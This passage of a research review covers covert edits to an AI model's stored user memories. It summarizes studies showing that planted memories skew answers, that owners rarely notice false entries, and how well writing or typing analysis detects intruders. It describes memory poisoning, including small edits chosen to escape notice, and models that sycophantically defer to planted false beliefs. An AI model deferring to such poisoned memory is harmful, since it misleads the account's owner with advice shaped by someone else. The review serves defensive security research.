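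With the matching profile, wrongful agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Averaged across the models, the increase was almost the same for high-stakes claims, where a mistake would matter more, as for medium-stakes ones.

Someone else's profile made almost no difference. The researchers wrote each message to suit one fictional person, so a profile chosen without regard to the message would often have had little to do with it. The result suggests only that a profile needs some connection to the question to affect the answer. A hijacker who replaced the owner's profile might still affect the answers, because one who wanted to influence the owner's financial decisions would write an entry about money.

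In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, then condensed each student's real conversations into a memory profile. Five models answered ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, where users had judged the original poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person asking was at fault.

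Adding a student's profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of such answers by 45 points, from a baseline of 30%. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. For the first three models, the full conversations, which ran to thousands of words, had a much smaller effect, between 2 and 12 points, than the profiles of a few lines made from them.

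Part of the reason may be that the researchers supplied each profile with a prompt to personalize the answer. They suspect that this prompt mattered more than the profile's contents. They compared answers with and without a profile, but didn't change a line in the profile and ask again. Their experiment shows that stored memories can make advice more flattering, but not how much a covert edit would change the advice.

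### Planted misconceptions

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, came closer to a hijacker's situation by putting false beliefs into memory through conversation. They started with 598 questions from existing tests of science, medicine and moral judgment. For each question, a language model invented a misconception that would lead to a particular wrong answer. Two copies of a model then played the user and the assistant in a short chat in which the user expressed the misconception.

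The researchers fed the chat to Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial services that developers use to give chatbots a memory. These services selected parts of the chat to store and supplied them when the researchers asked the original question. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the planted wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly before.

| What GPT-5.2 received with the question | Science and medicine | Moral judgment |
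|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full earlier chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied only one or two short notes, yet they changed about two in five correct answers. The full chat contained the same misconception but had far less effect. Bensal and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how these services choose what to store. The services tend to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection. In a variation where the assistant openly criticized the misconception, Mem0's notes did almost as much damage as when the assistant supported it. A hijacker who types a false belief into a chat might therefore distort later answers even if the assistant argues against the belief at the time.

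The models' general resistance to flattery didn't protect them here. The profiles in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment had barely affected Claude 4.6 Opus, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the planted moral answer 40.2% of the time with Mem0, compared with 1.6% when given the full chat.

The gap between the science and moral results probably reflects how much relevant information the model has without the user's help. A model that has learned some chemistry can use it to reject a user's mistake about the subject. It has less information to rely on in a moral dilemma, even though the researchers chose dilemmas on which people broadly agreed. It has no independent information about whether a particular person likes to take financial risks, so the memory may be all it can use. The moral results are therefore probably the better guide to the effect of a false preference, and may understate it.

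The results with true memories support this explanation. When the user in the earlier chat had been right, the stored information corrected 38% to 43% of the models' wrong answers on science and medicine, while false information changed fewer than one in ten of their right answers. The questions a model gets wrong are presumably those it is less sure about, where a note can more easily change its answer. On moral questions, true information corrected 72% to 87% of wrong answers, but these percentages probably rest on few cases, because GPT-5.2 answered only about ten of the 200 questions wrong without any memory.

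A remembered misconception is more likely to alter the answer to a factual question when the model is weaker or the question is harder. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added such misconceptions to factual questions, such as a user's memory of learning in school that the Great Wall is visible from space. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

Assistant makers can reduce the effect. Bensal and colleagues added a warning that memories might contain opinions or mistakes, which cut the rate of planted moral answers with Mem0 from 41.0% to 26.5%. Replacing the notes with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation cut it to 12.8%. ChatGPT's move from single notes to a synthesis of many chats might help in the same way. But the summary worked because it included the assistant's objection, and there is no objection to include when a hijacker types a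 false preference into the settings.

### Purchases, money, health and politics

Xiang and colleagues also tested cases in which a stored preference conflicts with better evidence. In one example, the user has a favourite laptop, but another laptop has better specifications for the job. When given the whole conversation history, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the preference in 40% of these cases, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, did so in 99%. An assistant that follows stored preferences in this way may also favour a product that a hijacker has recorded as the user's favourite.

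When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a general warning to use memory only where appropriate, its accuracy on these conflicts rose by 31.6 points with the full history, but its accuracy on questions that called for personal advice fell by 13 to 21 points across the memory systems they tried. Developers who want their assistants to be helpful in ordinary use may not accept that trade-off, particularly if they think hijacking is rare.

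Pulipaka and colleagues reported that models wrongly deferred to the user's stored beliefs in 98.6% of the financial cases and 88.9% of the health cases, but these figures come from only four financial cases and 17 health cases. The researchers had also used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers went wrong. Even so, GPT-5.2 avoided failure in 41% of all cases of this type. The results show that a well-chosen memory can mislead almost any of these models, but not how often an ordinary false entry would.

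None of these experiments reversed an assistant's memory of a person's attitude to debt and then asked it for financial advice, so the size of the effect in the savings example is unknown.

Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, including abortion, immigration and taxes. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Giving the model a student's chat history made no significant difference by itself. But when the model could work out the student's politics from the chats, its explanations moved towards those politics by about a quarter to half a point.

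GPT 4.1 Mini described the political views of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. Many people's chats evidently contain few clues to how they vote. A hijacker could write a false political position into memory, so the model wouldn't have to infer one. The model's explanations would then probably lean towards that position, though Jain and colleagues didn't test this.

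### When memories contradict each other

After a covert edit, the assistant may have two incompatible versions of the same preference. Thurrott quotes OpenAI's example of contradictory saved memories, in which a user is training for a marathon and has a sprained ankle. A sensible reader would conclude that the sprain had interrupted the training, and might similarly mistake a hijacker's edit for a genuine update.

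In *MemConflict*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both situations. They wrote histories of about 52 conversations each for 12 fictional users and ran them through six memory systems. In some cases a fact about the user really changed, while in others a later conversation contradicted a fact that should have stayed fixed. The table shows how often each system then answered correctly, and how often it recognized a contradiction when asked about one.

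| Memory system | Gave the new fact after a real change | Kept the true fact after a false statement | Recognized the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36.0% | 26.4% | 25.0% |
| LangMem | 49.7% | 19.4% | 20.8% |
| Letta | 39.6% | 22.2% | 20.3% |
| MemOS | 37.9% | 43.8% | 23.6% |
| Mem0 | 12.2% | 19.4% | 15.3% |
| Memobase | 40.6% | 41.7% | 6.9% |

No system kept the true fact even half the time. LangMem was the best at accepting real changes and tied for the worst at resisting false ones, as one would expect from a system that tends to keep the latest statement. But the trade-off isn't strict, since Memobase did fairly well on both and Mem0 did poorly.

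Some wrong answers did not repeat the false statement. In the cases with a false statement, systems retrieved the true memory among their first three results only 29% to 57% of the time, so many errors may have come from failing to find it. The test was also easier in one respect than detecting a covert edit, because it changed facts that should stay fixed, and a system can reasonably distrust such a change. A covert edit could alter something people do change their minds about, such as saving money.

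Xiang and colleagues tested whether an assistant would use a fictional user's current preference after the user had changed or reversed an earlier one. With the full history, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the current preference in 78% of cases and relied on the outdated one in 16%. With Mem0 in place of the full history, it relied on the outdated one in 41%. Qwen3-8B did much worse. With Mem0, it was right 53% of the time when it received only the new preference, but 26% when it received both the old and new ones.

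A capable model with a complete record therefore usually uses the newest version of a preference. This would help a hijacker right after an edit, when the false preference is the newest. It could later help the owner, who only has to mention the real preference again, provided the memory system records it. A weaker memory system might accidentally protect the owner by failing to record the hijacker's change.

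The wording of a change may also matter. *VehicleMemBench* (2026), a test for in-car assistants that several people share, distinguishes a preference that has changed from one the system recorded wrongly. The assistant should put a changed preference ahead of the old one, which it may still remember, but it should completely remove a preference that was recorded wrongly. A hijacker who writes "I never wanted to save, you got that wrong" would be asking a well-designed assistant to delete the entry that could expose the fraud.

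Systems can also blend a user's misconception with the assistant's correction. When Bensal and colleagues made Mem0 treat the assistant's replies as if the user had written them, it often recorded both as one confused opinion belonging to the user. That reduced the number of planted answers, but the record no longer showed who had said what.

The experiments give little evidence on whether an assistant would ask the owner which version of a memory is right. Tao and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both scored answers against a single correct one, so a system that replied with a question would probably have lost marks. They also did not test on its own the simplest defence, in which the owner restates the true preference in the same message as the request.

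Bensal and colleagues found that a plain retraction works well if it comes early. When the user accepted the assistant's correction before the end of the original chat, the rate of planted moral answers with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Challenging an answer afterwards may be less useful. When Xiang and colleagues followed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers with "Are you sure?", its average accuracy fell under every memory system they tried. An account owner who senses that something is wrong would probably do better to state their real preference than to ask the assistant to check itself.

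### Whether a false entry reaches the answer

In most of these experiments, the researchers put the memory directly in the model's prompt or used a system that returned only a few notes. A real account may hold hundreds of conversations, and one false entry can't influence an answer if the assistant never retrieves it.

How often this happens depends on the assistant's design. Pulipaka and colleagues cite people who extracted the hidden instructions of commercial assistants and found that the instructions usually include the user's saved memories from the start of each conversation. An assistant designed this way receives the false note every time, even if the question is about something else. This evidence predates ChatGPT's rebuilt memory, and OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the new system passes to the model for each answer.

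Other designs pick out only the memories that seem related to the question. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter that compared the meaning of each memory with that of the question. Its strictest setting reduced wrongful deference from 88% of cases to 14%, but the models then missed or only partly used helpful memories in 97% of the cases that needed them, up from 20%. A filter that strict would make the memory almost useless, so a working product has to let through most entries related to the question, including false ones.

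An entry's position also matters. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the matching profile raised wrongful agreement by 7 points when it came just before the message, but by only 3.9 points when about 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation, roughly the length of a short novel, separated the two. Text near the question, as it might be in a new chat, would probably have more influence than the same text at the start of a very long chat.

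The artificial profiles can be realistic in size. The sets in *PersistBench* averaged ten memories, which is between the averages from the two studies of donated ChatGPT memories. They are a poorer match for ChatGPT's current system, where the owner's real preference might appear in dozens of places, because many of the laboratory tests gave the model nothing that contradicted the planted belief.

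The models are also from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may handle doubtful memories better or follow them more closely. Mem0, Zep and the other systems in these tests are real products, but mostly tools for developers, so ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini may not produce the same percentages. Outside researchers could measure the effect more directly by taking two ChatGPT accounts with identical histories, changing one preference in one of them, and asking both the same questions.

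## Experiments and surveys on whether the owner would notice

An owner can discover a covert edit by reading the assistant's saved memories or by noticing that its answers no longer suit them. Interviews and surveys since 2024 show that people rarely read these memories, but the researchers did not secretly change one to see whether its owner would object. The closest evidence comes from psychology experiments in which researchers altered people's recorded choices and then asked them to explain those choices.

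### Whether owners look at the memory page

For *Ghost of the past*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 people in China, 39 of whom had used ChatGPT. Only five understood that an assistant could keep information from one conversation to the next. Thirty were unaware of the notice that appears when the assistant saves something, and 35 had never opened the page that lists its memories. Of the five who had, three deleted everything and two kept everything, so none seems to have corrected an individual entry.

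After the researchers explained how memory works, 35 participants gave privacy as a reason to manage it, while 14 mentioned accuracy. Someone who checks the saved notes for secrets may skip over a false one that seems harmless.

These participants were on average under 23, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts on a campus. ChatGPT's memory feature was also less than a year old at the time, so more people may know about it now. But Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) still found misunderstandings common when they interviewed 18 Chinese users, again mostly young and well educated, for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Some believed that their conversations became part of the assistant's training data. Others believed that it forgot everything when a chat ended, which would give them no reason to look for a false entry. One had switched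 memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

The controls are also easy to overlook. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), participants completed set tasks with a chatbot whose memory switch was in the profile menu, as it is in ChatGPT, and none of them looked for it. When the researchers added a panel that displayed this switch and another privacy setting, eight of the ten participants explored the settings and five used at least one.

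Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, gave people a stronger reason to look. They recruited 15 people who had previously wanted an AI to forget something, and had them use a test assistant with 12 saved memories and eight old conversations. Each participant sent a prepared message containing sensitive information, then imagined not wanting the assistant to keep it. Only three found the memory page on their own. Seven asked the chatbot to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation.

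These participants knew what they wanted to remove, so an owner who suspects nothing is probably less likely to reach the page. But the test assistant was unfamiliar, and some people may already know where to find the page in the product they use every day. One participant's approach was to ask the chatbot what it remembered and then check the list if necessary. An owner who did this might see the false entry in the chatbot's answer.

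For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) surveyed a larger group of 400 ChatGPT users in the United States. They guided the users to their list of memories and asked how many entries it had, whether they had known about the feature, and whether they planned to remove anything. The article is about how personalization changes a chatbot's answers and doesn't report the survey responses, which could have shown how common awareness of the feature is. The published figures on awareness therefore come from small groups of people, many of whom used earlier versions of the products.

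### Entries that the owner doesn't recognize

Owners may not recognize much of the list of saved memories even if nobody has hijacked their account. Dash and colleagues examined entries that ChatGPT had saved, and for nearly all of them detected no request from the user to save them. Some of the 146 people in Xu and colleagues' survey learned only afterwards that an assistant had kept something they told it. Earlier studies that Xu and colleagues review found that people were often surprised by what an assistant had retained, and uncomfortable when it misrepresented them.

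An assistant can also turn a passing remark into a lasting description of the user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models by having them write memory notes after chats about everyday topics, such as organizing a garage or planning a dinner menu. When the user had made a certain passing remark, 78% to 100% of the notes, depending on the model, mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms. Without the remark, at most 5% did. An owner who later reads that they are anxious about numbers may have forgotten the remark.

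An unfamiliar entry is therefore poor evidence of a hijacking. Owners who have found several odd but genuine entries may also start ignoring odd entries, which would make a false one easier to miss.

People notice some memory errors when they affect an answer. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 interviews, one participant complained that old questions about combustion kept appearing in material for an unrelated course. Another found that the chatbot kept changing code to fit a requirement from the start of the conversation. That participant got around the problem by starting again in a new environment, which would not remove a false saved memory.

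The coding example may not have involved saved memory, since a chatbot also rereads the current conversation. Participants often confused the two. An owner who gets strange advice may similarly blame the wording of their question and never think to check the memory page.

Whether an owner notices a false memory also depends on how the assistant uses it. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports what eight users of AI companions said about specific occasions when a companion had remembered, forgotten or spontaneously mentioned something about them. A companion that mentions a false memory gives its user an obvious chance to object, but a general assistant may recommend a riskier investment without saying that it relied on a note about the owner's attitude to risk.

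### The moral survey with reversed answers

Research on choice blindness suggests that an owner who reads the false entry could still accept it. Choice blindness is people's failure to notice that someone has replaced their choice with a different one.

*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarizes the first well-known experiment, in which participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces. The researcher then handed them the chosen picture and asked them to explain their decision. In three of the 15 rounds, the researcher used a card trick to hand them the rejected picture instead. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some justified their choice with a feature that only the rejected face had.

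A choice between two strangers' faces has few consequences, so people may not remember it well. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would also accept a reversal of their moral views. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements on current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

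The questionnaire had two pages on a clipboard. A lightly glued slip on the first page carried some of the statements and hid versions with the opposite meaning. When the participant folded this page over the back of the clipboard to continue, a patch of stronger glue there pulled the slip off. The participant's ratings stayed on the page but now applied to the reversed statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to agree just as strongly that governments should be allowed to monitor it.

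The researcher then asked the participant to turn back to the first page, read three answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three were reversed. To prevent misunderstandings, the researcher restated the position as a question, beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that". Afterwards, they asked increasingly direct questions to find out whether the participant had felt anything was wrong.

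Participants corrected only 47% of the reversals, even counting those they reported only when questioned afterwards. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Three independent raters read the participants' explanations without knowing their original ratings, and judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their original view at least once.

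Indifference doesn't fully explain these results. Hall and colleagues excluded neutral ratings, and the reversals that people missed had moved their ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was strong, but they still missed 31% of reversals when that rating was at either end of the scale. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice reversals than the others.

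Reversing a strong rating also moves it further than reversing a moderate one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an opinion's strength from the effect of the size of the change. If size matters, an owner would be less likely to notice a hijacker's edit if it were small. They might overlook a change from "avoids debt" to "prefers to avoid debt" even if they would notice a reversal.

### Lasting effects and versions with AI

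Accepting a false record may change what a person prefers. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated choice blindness in various areas, and that people can show an increased preference for the swapped option within seconds. Hall and colleagues suspected that the reversed moral views might have lasted, but they told every participant about the trick at the end and did not test this.

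*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites later experiments in which swapped preferences for faces carried over into subsequent choices and secretly reversed political attitudes shifted people's voting intentions. If a false memory had the same effect, the account's owner might gradually come to agree with it and then have less reason to object to the assistant's answers. This is more speculative, because the people in the moral survey had just defended the reversed position aloud, and reading a line in the settings may influence someone much less.

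Wu also ran a new version with chatbot answers. AI companies pay people to choose the better of two answers and use the choices to train their models. Fifty participants did this task online. Four times each, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer for its accuracy, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

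The participants had no personal stake in these texts, which may be why they missed more swaps than people in the moral survey did. An entry about the owner's own values might be easier to recognize. But the study of children and adolescents reported in its title that self-relevance did not moderate choice blindness, so a personal subject may offer less protection than expected.

People can also notice a change without objecting to it. Nine of Wu's participants reported none of the swaps during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. Some account owners might likewise find an entry slightly odd and leave it alone.

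*Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic involving food and drink, reports that the original experiment worked better with a live experimenter than on a computer screen. Owners might therefore catch more false entries on a settings page than participants did in the park. However, Wu's participants worked entirely on a screen and still missed 91% of the swaps.

In a separate test, Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two answers and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models could still see their earlier choice and the reasons they had given for it. When they had given only a choice, without reasons, four models became significantly more likely to accept the claim. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

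This result is about models' own choices, not their users' preferences. Still, it suggests that an assistant might be more likely to spot a reversed preference if it can compare the edited note with the old chats in which the owner explained the original preference.

### How well the comparison fits an assistant's memory

The moral survey most resembles an edit to ChatGPT's custom instructions, because in both cases the person sees altered text that they believe records their own stated view. The participants in the park had only minutes to forget their answers, whereas an owner may not reread their custom instructions for a year. By then, they may remember roughly what they wrote but not the exact words.

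Saved memories are less like the survey ratings, because the owner knows that ChatGPT wrote most of them. Survey participants had marked the ratings themselves, so to reject one they had to conclude that they had made a mistake. An owner who reads a memory saying they see little point in saving money can conclude that ChatGPT misunderstood them. The owner also has no researcher beside them restating the false position and asking for reasons, although Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections feel easy for participants.

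The researcher made the survey participants read the altered text aloud, which gave them an advantage over most owners. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 interviews, only five of the 40 participants had ever opened the memory page. If the same proportion of owners opened it after an edit, and 47% of those who did recognized the false entry, about 6% of owners would discover the edit this way. The two figures come from very different groups, so this is only a rough illustration. Still, most edits could go undiscovered even if owners recognized every false entry they read, because so few would open the page.

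However, the survey gave people only one opportunity to notice each reversal, while a false memory can affect many answers. If a hijacker records a vegetarian as a meat-eater, the vegetarian might notice the first time they ask for a recipe. An owner who hates paying interest might object when ChatGPT suggests a loan, even if they have never seen the memory page. If the answer includes a Sources list, they could find the false entry there.

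Other edits produce less obvious errors. A recommendation for a slightly riskier investment or a more sympathetic explanation of a tax policy can look like an ordinary answer, and the owner usually has no unaffected answer to compare it with. A hijacker who wants to stay unnoticed would probably choose a subject like these and make a small change. That change might influence any single decision less, but it could stay in the account longer.

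An owner who notices the false entry may still not suspect a hijacker. Almost nobody in the moral survey realized the researchers had changed the page. Those who caught a reversal generally assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. An account owner might likewise blame the assistant and only correct the entry, which would leave the hijacker logged in and able to change it again.

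## Experiments on detecting a different speaker from the conversation

The service might detect a hijacker even if the owner never notices the false memory the hijacker wrote. It has a long record of how the owner writes and when they log in, and another person is unlikely to match that record exactly. Researchers have tried to recognize people from their reviews, emails, social media posts and typing, and recently from real chatbot prompts. However, no published test appears to have used assistant accounts that were actually hijacked, so all the evidence comes from related tasks.

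### Signals that someone else is typing

A hijacker may be detectable from their writing. One account owner types "pls fix this" without a capital letter, while another writes full sentences with semicolons. People also differ in what they ask about and how they ask. If an owner had spent two years pasting in error messages from accounting software, a request for help with a love letter would stand out, even if the spelling and punctuation stayed the same.

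Typing rhythm is a separate signal. *TempCharBERT* (2024) describes programs that measure the time between keystrokes, either while the user enters a password or throughout the session. Of the two, only the session-long check could catch a hijacker with a stolen session token.

The service can also look at the circumstances in which an account is used. *LABBA* (2026), which proposes using a language model to help verify users from their behaviour, argues that such a system should consider the state of the device, the user's past interactions and patterns over time. OpenAI used this kind of evidence when it traced the strange chats in Chase Whiteside's account to logins from Sri Lanka.

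The assistant may have less evidence about who is writing than the company that runs it. A language model that receives only the text of a message can compare the wording with old chats, but it can't measure how fast someone typed, which the website or app would have to record.

How useful each signal is depends on the hijacker. An unfamiliar device or location may expose a stranger abroad, unless they use the anti-detect browsers and proxy servers that Kirk found on sale. A partner on the owner's laptop uses the same device and home network, probably at the usual times of day, so only the writing and typing are likely to differ. Someone who reads old chats and types nothing gives the service no writing to compare.

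### How authorship verification works

Authorship verification means deciding from the writing alone whether the same person wrote two texts. A program typically converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its style, then measures the distance between the two lists. A short distance suggests the same author.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, compared six programs on Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. The best was a version of LUAR trained on Reddit posts. It gave two reviews by the same person an average distance of 0.197 and two reviews by different people an average of 0.371. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two groups, so the program would attribute any pair closer than that to one author.

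The distances for same-author and different-author pairs overlapped. A random same-author pair was closer than a random different-author pair about 96% of the time, which is good but leaves errors on both sides of the threshold. If a service used these distances to check accounts, it would miss a hijacker whose writing scored 0.25 against the owner's and raise a false alarm for an owner who scored 0.28 against their own old texts.

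Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Lowering it to 0.20 would catch more hijackers, but it could also flag almost half of the owners' genuine texts, since their average distance is 0.197. *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023) describes this as a choice between security and convenience. To compare systems without making that choice, researchers often report the equal error rate. *Free-Text Keystroke Dynamics for User Authentication* (2021) explains that this is the error rate at the threshold where both errors are equally common. An equal error rate of 10% means the system misses 10% of impostors and wrongly rejects 10% of genuine users. A company with millions of customers would probably choose a threshold that gives far fewer false alarms but misses more hijackers.

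Topic can mislead these programs. They may mistake an owner with a new hobby for a stranger, or a hijacker who asks about the owner's usual subjects for the owner. For some tests in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) therefore replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels and kept the small connecting words and the punctuation. "Please fix my budget spreadsheet" would then keep little of its wording except "my". A single chatbot prompt may contain too few small words to compare, though a long email contains enough.

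### The problem of short messages

Other tests confirm that length matters. *AuthBench* (2026) had language models search a collection for texts by the same author and counted how often one appeared among the first five results. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded for 13.5% of short documents and 54.3% of extra-long ones. The best model for short documents reached only 18.7%. Verification also improved with length.

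Language models have given researchers new ways to verify authorship. *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (2024) reports that general-purpose models did better than older ones based on BERT, even without training for the task. A company could therefore, in principle, ask a chatbot whether a new message sounds like the account's owner. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) instead uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to text, and *GerAV* (2026) trains models specifically to verify German texts. These methods may get more information from a message, but short messages are still a problem. In *GerAV*, the language models not trained for the task and the other comparison methods also did better with longer texts.

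*Mind the Gap* (2025) found that people's messages to assistants are shorter, more direct, less formal and grammatically simpler than their messages to other people. This is another reason that results for emails or reviews may not carry over to chatbots. A service would therefore do better to compare new prompts with the owner's old prompts than with the owner's emails.

### Recognizing people from their prompts

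In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) tested 20 prompts from each of 1,034 people in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The median prompt was just 98 characters long. They used only the first message of each conversation, because people may start to imitate a chatbot's wording as they talk to it.

The researchers' best system matched a new prompt to the correct known user 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Programs that compared exact words and phrases generally did better than those that compared meaning, which suggests that people have stable habits of wording even in brief requests.

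Deciding whether a prompt came from a known user was much harder. The lowest equal error rate was 38.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. At a stricter threshold that let through 1% of strangers' prompts, the same word-based system accepted 16.6% of genuine ones. A service using this threshold would question the owner on roughly five in six prompts.

The test was harder than checking one account for a hijacker. Patel and colleagues compared each stranger's prompt with the profiles of more than 800 people and kept the closest match, so the stranger had hundreds of chances to resemble someone, while a hijacker has to resemble one particular owner. They also identified people by their internet addresses, which several people can share, so some profiles may have mixed different writers. A real detector could also combine all the prompts in a session.

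However, some of the 64.2% may come from people who repeatedly sent nearly the same prompt. Patel and colleagues favoured the users with the most prompts and describe no step to remove near-duplicates. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, cleaned a larger version of WildChat and found that most conversations whose openings or endings matched another user's came from automated bots.

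Pham and colleagues tested whether an AI company could recognize its customers after they switched to an anonymous service. They matched the most recent quarter of conversations against older ones from known users. With a setting that wrongly matched at least one conversation for 10% of unknown users, they correctly matched at least one for 50% to 75% of people using AI coding tools, but for only about 10% of WildChat users.

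The test included only about 30 known users in the coding group, compared with 500 to 1,500 for WildChat, and the coding users had more conversations each on average. Programmers also tend to return to the same project, which may make them easier to recognize by topic. Match rates fell when the earlier conversations were out of date, so a profile of an owner's writing from two years ago may be a poor guide to how they write now.

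Pham and colleagues counted a person as recognized if the system correctly matched at least one of their conversations, even if it missed all the others. This makes sense for measuring a loss of anonymity, but a hijack detector has to classify the particular session in which the hijacker appears.

### Typing rhythm

Typing studies report much lower error rates. *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018) tested 736 people with a combination of methods and a separate threshold for each person. On average, the system accepted 0.8% of impostors and rejected 1.3% of genuine users. Error rates varied widely between people, and for the person with the worst results, the mean of the two rates was 18%.

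Early methods of identifying people by how they type worked mainly when everyone typed the same thing, such as a password. According to *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation in a Global Pandemic* (2020), one method's accuracy fell from 90% to 23% when people could type whatever they liked. Later systems handle free typing far better, with reported error rates under 5%.

Keystroke systems still need a large enough sample of typing. *TypeNet* (2020) cites one that made almost no errors on samples of 500 keystrokes, which is about five prompts of the median length in *PromptPrint*. It also cites one that decided after three seconds but had been tested on only 37 people. At a threshold that let through 0.1% of impostors, this second system accepted 81.6% of genuine users, so it would have raised a false alarm for nearly one in five.

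Building the owner's typing profile does not take long. In *Recurrent neural network-based user authentication for freely typed keystroke data* (2018), the best method had an equal error rate of 1.00% with 1,000 keystrokes of training data and 0.76% with 5,000. An active chatbot user could type that much within days.

The table compares the main results. The last column shows how well each method did at its own task, but the measures differ, so it can't be used to rank the methods.

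| Study | Material | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Ishihara | Reviews of about 700 words | 2,144 | Same-author pairs closer than different-author pairs 96% of the time |
| Patel and colleagues | Prompts with a median of 98 characters | 1,034 | Equal error rate of 38.1% |
| Pham and colleagues | Coding conversations with a median of 58 words | About 30 known users | At least one correct match for 50% to 75% |
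| Pham and colleagues | WildChat conversations with a median of 45 words | 500 to 1,500 known users | At least one correct match for about 10% |
| *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* | Typing rhythm | 736 | 0.8% of impostors accepted, 1.3% of genuine users rejected |

Typing rhythm looks like the better signal, especially when the intruder is the user's partner, but nobody in these studies was using a chatbot. People typing prompts may stop to think, correct a question halfway through or switch from a laptop to a phone. Typing profiles also become outdated. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) followed people for only eight weeks as they typed set words such as "football", whereas an assistant account may stay in use for years.

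### Earlier work on social media accounts

Companies and researchers faced a similar problem when criminals began taking over social media accounts. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) presented COMPA, a system that learned an account's normal behaviour from its past messages and checked each new message against that pattern. This worked well for high-profile accounts, which tend to behave consistently, but ordinary people's accounts varied too much for one unusual message to be good evidence of a takeover.

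COMPA dealt with this by looking for campaigns. It grouped similar messages from many accounts and raised an alarm only if a large share of them broke the usual pattern of the account that sent them. This approach might catch someone who planted the same product recommendation in thousands of assistant accounts, but not a user's partner who changed a single line in one account.

Seyler, Li and Zhai (2018) relied more directly on language in *Identifying Compromised Accounts on Social Media Using Statistical Text Analysis*. They expected an attacker's words to differ measurably from the owner's, and reported promising results on a collection of more than 129 million tweets. A more recent system, StyloCPA, looks for sudden changes of style in a user's timeline. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), such a change may mean someone has sold the account or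 automated it. Someone who hijacks an assistant account may type for only five minutes, which leaves much less text to analyze than a buyer who keeps posting.

People who hijack social media accounts also usually want to post something publicly, such as a scam link, and the post is often unlike anything the owner would write. But a hijacker who asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet could easily pass for the owner.

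*Compromised account detection using authorship verification* (2022) reviews these methods and reports accuracies of 80% for one and 98.6% for COMPA. Accuracy can be misleading when hijackings are rare. If one account in 10,000 is hijacked, a program that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate.

### Why most alarms would be false

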